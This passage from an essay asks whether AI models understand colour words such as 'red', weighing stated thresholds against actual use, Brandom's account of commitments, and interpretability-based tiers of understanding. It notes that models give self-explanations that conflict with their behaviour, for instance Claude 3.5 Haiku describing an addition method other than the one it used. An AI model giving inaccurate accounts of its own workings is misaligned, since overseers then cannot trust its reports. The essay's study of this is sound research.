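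These cases show that a speaker can share a word's meaning while explaining it badly, but they don't show that the speaker fully understands it. Burge describes his patient's understanding as incomplete. Putnam also requires speakers to know a minimum about a word. He thinks there isn't much point in talking about tigers with someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger.

Relying on experts is also less of an excuse for "red" than for "elm". The excuse works for "corked", a wine taster's word for a musty fault that many drinkers can't identify. But most sighted people can recognise red as well as anybody can, so they have no expert to defer to.

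### Answering for what one says

Robert Brandom offers the best reason to think explanation matters. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes conversation as a game in which players track what each has committed to and whether each is entitled to it. A speaker who says "The scarf is red" is committed to the scarf being coloured and not green all over. If someone challenges her with good reason, she must show she is entitled to the claim or withdraw it.

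Someone who calls a scarf red can defend the claim in several ways. She can give a reason, such as that the label says "scarlet", pass the question on to whoever told her, or say that she looked at the scarf in daylight and can tell red when she sees it. None of these requires a theory of how she applies the word. Brandom, like Ryle, thinks explicit rules depend on skills people have before they state any rules.

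Brandom's account allows a speaker's stated rule to be wrong, but it requires her to respond when her claims conflict. When Claude Opus 4.6 gave 30 per cent as its threshold for "red", estimated that an apple was at most 25 per cent red and still called the apple red, it committed itself to three claims that can't all be true. If a person noticed such a conflict and kept asserting all three claims, others would no longer know what she meant by "red", because they couldn't tell what followed from her calling something red.

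People also use explanations to teach each other words. Suppose a father uses "red" correctly but tells his daughter that a thing is red only if it is red all over. If she believes him, she will deny that ladybirds are red. He understands the word but has taught it badly. If most explanations were this poor, people could not use them to teach or correct each other, but the practice can work even if some speakers explain badly. A model could have the opposite problem, giving a child an excellent definition of a word that it misapplies itself.

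Explaining also helps the speaker. Mills and Keil (2004) say in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults recognise they understand something less well than they thought by trying to explain it. The arthritis patient likewise improves his use of the word because he can learn from the doctor's explanation. In both cases, a person's explanations and the rest of what they think can correct each other.

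This supports a weaker premise. A speaker who understands a word can usually recognise a conflict between their explanation and their use once someone points it out, and then gives up one or explains why the two are compatible. The chess player meets this standard, since he protests at forbidden moves, and so does the arthritis patient. The shopper with the stockings might too, if the interviewer showed her how all the shoppers had chosen.

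Nemitz and colleagues didn't check whether models pass this test with colour words. GPT-4o seemed to recognise that its word didn't rhyme when Mancoridis and colleagues asked about it, but this doesn't show that it would correct its use afterwards. An experimenter could show Opus its three claims, let it revise them, and then check whether its answers about the next 20 apples fit the revised claims.

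### Whether anything else explains the conflicts

The second premise of the argument from conflict is that models' self-explanations of perceptual words often conflict with how they use those words. The threshold study establishes this for one unusual question about colour. The evidence on definitions mostly concerns other concepts, so it is only suggestive about "red" and even weaker for "bitter" or "loud".

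The third premise is that nothing else explains the conflicts as well as a lack of understanding does. This is hard to believe for stated thresholds. People almost never say what percentage of something must be red for it to count as "red", so a model has few examples to learn a good answer from, and it may produce the number by a process unrelated to how it names colours. Some of the models also misjudged how much of a drawing was coloured.

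The comparison with people is a stronger objection to inferring a lack of understanding from a wrong explanation. On average, participants named the colour at roughly half the level that their own rules required. If a gap of that size showed a lack of understanding, many of them wouldn't understand "red". Misjudging percentages could explain the gap in people, but the same explanation must then be allowed for a model that misjudges them.

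### Four kinds of conflict

The argument is more promising for some conflicts than for others. Suppose a shop has one red-and-white striped scarf, about a third red, on a shelf of blue-and-white ones. A customer sends a vision-language model a photo of the shelf and asks it to mark "the red one". Anyone in the shop would mark the red-and-white scarf.

| Kind of conflict | What the model does | What this is evidence of |
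|---|---|---|
| Right use, wrong explanation | It marks the red-striped scarf but says that a scarf is red only if at least half of it is | The model describes its own use badly |
| Right explanation, wrong use | It says "the red one" means the scarf with red stripes, then marks a blue-and-white one | The model can't reliably apply the word, or didn't see the stripes |
| A rule that shifts with context | It says half of a scarf must be red when it looks at this one, and three-quarters when it looks at one that is almost all red | The model has no fixed threshold |
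| An explanation copied from others | It marks the right scarf and says the red reminded it of its grandmother's coat | The model got its reason from human writing |

A model that uses a word correctly but explains its use wrongly is much like the people who named colours well below their own thresholds. The customer still gets the scarf she wanted. She would be unwise to use the model's rule to predict which scarf it will mark next time, but that is a reason to distrust its explanation rather than its understanding of "red".

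The opposite conflict, in which a model defines "red" well but misapplies it, is much more serious, because a model that takes images should be able to pick out red things, as a sighted customer can. An experimenter would first have to check that it could see the colour of the scarves' stripes, for instance by asking it to match them to a colour sample without using any colour words. If it could match them and still marked blue scarves when asked for red ones, its good definition would be very weak evidence that it understood the word. Mancoridis and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in older models, though not with perceptual words.

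A threshold that changes with the alternatives is a sign of competence. If all the other scarves were solid red, for example, shoppers might stop calling the striped one "the red one". In the threshold study, however, the models' thresholds rose with the amount of colour in the drawing while the alternatives stayed the same, which looks more like adjusting the rule to fit the case.

People's thresholds were also lower when the researchers asked for them after the drawings instead of before. The effect was small relative to the variation between people. The two averages differed by 0.38 standard deviations, and the standard deviation was about 22 points.

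The model's explanation about its grandmother's coat is false because the model has no grandmother, but it may still fit how the model uses "red". People also borrow their explanations, if Nisbett and Wilson are right that they rely on shared ideas about why people choose things. Those ideas are about people, so they will often be roughly true of a person who borrows them, but a model works differently. We should therefore expect borrowed explanations to be less accurate for models, even if models and people arrive at them in the same way.

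### How much correct use is enough

The first premise of the argument from use is that whatever uses a word competently, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones, understands it. The argument's strength depends on what competent use includes. If it includes only applying the word to the right things, then Brandom's parrot, which says "That's red" at the right moments but infers nothing, understands "red". Most people would reject that, so competent use must at least include inference. If it also includes responding to correction and explaining the word, as Baker and Hacker's criteria suggest, the premise becomes very plausible, but researchers would have to show much more before they could say that a model uses the word competently.

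Models have trouble even applying colour words when the cases are unusual enough. Nemitz and colleagues included drawings with no colour. When these showed familiar objects, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5-9B named a colour for 15 to 25 per cent of them, as if a blank outline of a strawberry were red. People and Opus never did. So these four models must have followed their rules slightly less well on blank drawings of familiar objects than on fully coloured ones.

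When a fifth of a drawing had the object's usual colour, all five models named that colour more than half the time, while about 70 per cent of people's answers were "white". On plain shapes, the models answered much as people did. The difference on drawings is better evidence against competent use than any case of a model breaking a threshold it made up, because it comes from comparing the models with other speakers.

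It is less clear how much this mistake matters. A child who calls an uncoloured strawberry red may know what red is but think the question is about strawberries in general. The researchers asked what colour the object was "in the image", which was enough to prevent this mistake in people. If a model also avoided it when told to describe only the ink on the page, we should conclude that it had misread the question. If it still said "red", its answer would be based on the usual colour of strawberries instead of the image, and a customer couldn't rely on it to describe an unusual scarf.

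Using a word competently doesn't generally require following one's own stated rule for it. That depends on what the speaker was doing when she stated the rule. If she was describing how she already uses "red", a mismatch between the rule and her use means the description was wrong and she should change it. But people also state rules to bind themselves. If a client and a designer agree that any tile at least half red goes in the "red" box, a designer who puts a one-third red tile there has misapplied the word as they agreed to use it. An apple grader is bound by official color percentages in the same way.

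Both the participants in the threshold study and the models could have taken the slider question as asking them either to describe how they use the word or to set a rule for using it. An experimenter could separate the two by telling a model to apply a given threshold. If the model still called a one-third red strawberry "red" under a rule of 50 per cent, it would have failed to use the word as instructed, whatever it said about itself.

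### Tiers of understanding

Both arguments assume that a model either understands "red" or doesn't. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, instead propose three tiers of understanding, based on how a model organises what it has learned. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping the connections within it.

Beckmann and Queloz say a model has *conceptual understanding* when it connects different appearances of a thing or property to a single internal feature, usually a direction in its activation space. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures and to descriptions in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum,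 the model claimed to be the bridge and praised its own "beautiful orange color", so the feature helped cause the model's output. For a property that comes in degrees, such as redness or loudness, Beckmann and Queloz expect the strength of the feature to track how much of the property is present.

In *state-of-the-world understanding*, a model connects features into facts, such as the fact that strawberries are red, and may keep track of facts that change. Researchers trained a small model on written records of Othello games, without showing it a board, and could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations. When they altered its internal record of a square, it made moves that were legal only on the altered board.

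In *principled understanding*, a model replaces a store of separate facts with a procedure that produces them. One small network learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, where 55 + 71 = 13 because the count starts again after 112. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it got nearly all the new ones right. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add *a* and *b*, it gives each possible answer *c* a score that depends on

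cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where *k* is how many times faster the angle turns. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 leaves exactly one full turn, so the cosine is 1. With *k* = 1, the neighbouring answers 12 and 14 get about 0.998, which is too close for comfort, so the network combines five different values of *k* to make the right answer stand out.

That network has reached the highest tier, yet it can't explain anything because it outputs only numbers. None of the tiers requires a model to explain itself. If Beckmann and Queloz are right about what understanding is, a wrong explanation matters only as evidence of how the model is organised, and it is often weak evidence. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added correctly by one method but described a different one.

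The tiers also make the conflicts less surprising. Beckmann and Queloz stress that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude ones in the same model. The Othello model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were then good enough. A vision-language model might similarly have a good feature for redness and a stored fact that strawberries are red, both of which influence its answer. With a circle, only the redness feature would influence the answer. This would fit the models' better results on plain shapes, but researchers would have to trace the mechanisms to confirm it.

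Organisation may not be enough for understanding. A pocket calculator has a compact procedure for addition, and few people think it understands numbers. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network discovered its procedure by learning, while engineers built the calculator's. But if someone copied the network's procedure into a calculator, the copy would have the same organisation, and it would be strange if only the original understood.

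The top tier may also be of little use for a word like "red". Addition has a principle that generates all the answers, whereas the boundary between red and orange depends largely on where English speakers happen to draw it. A person can understand "red" without finding a deeper principle, so a model shouldn't need one either. The lower tiers are more useful here, as are the four grades of mastery, which describe what a speaker can do with the word rather than how they do it.

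An experiment could show how closely a model's use of a word is connected to its explanation of that word. Researchers could find a feature for redness in a vision-language model, weaken it, and show the model a red scarf. If the model stopped calling the scarf red but still gave blood and tomatoes as examples of red things, its explanation of "red" would depend on something other than the feature it uses to recognise the colour.
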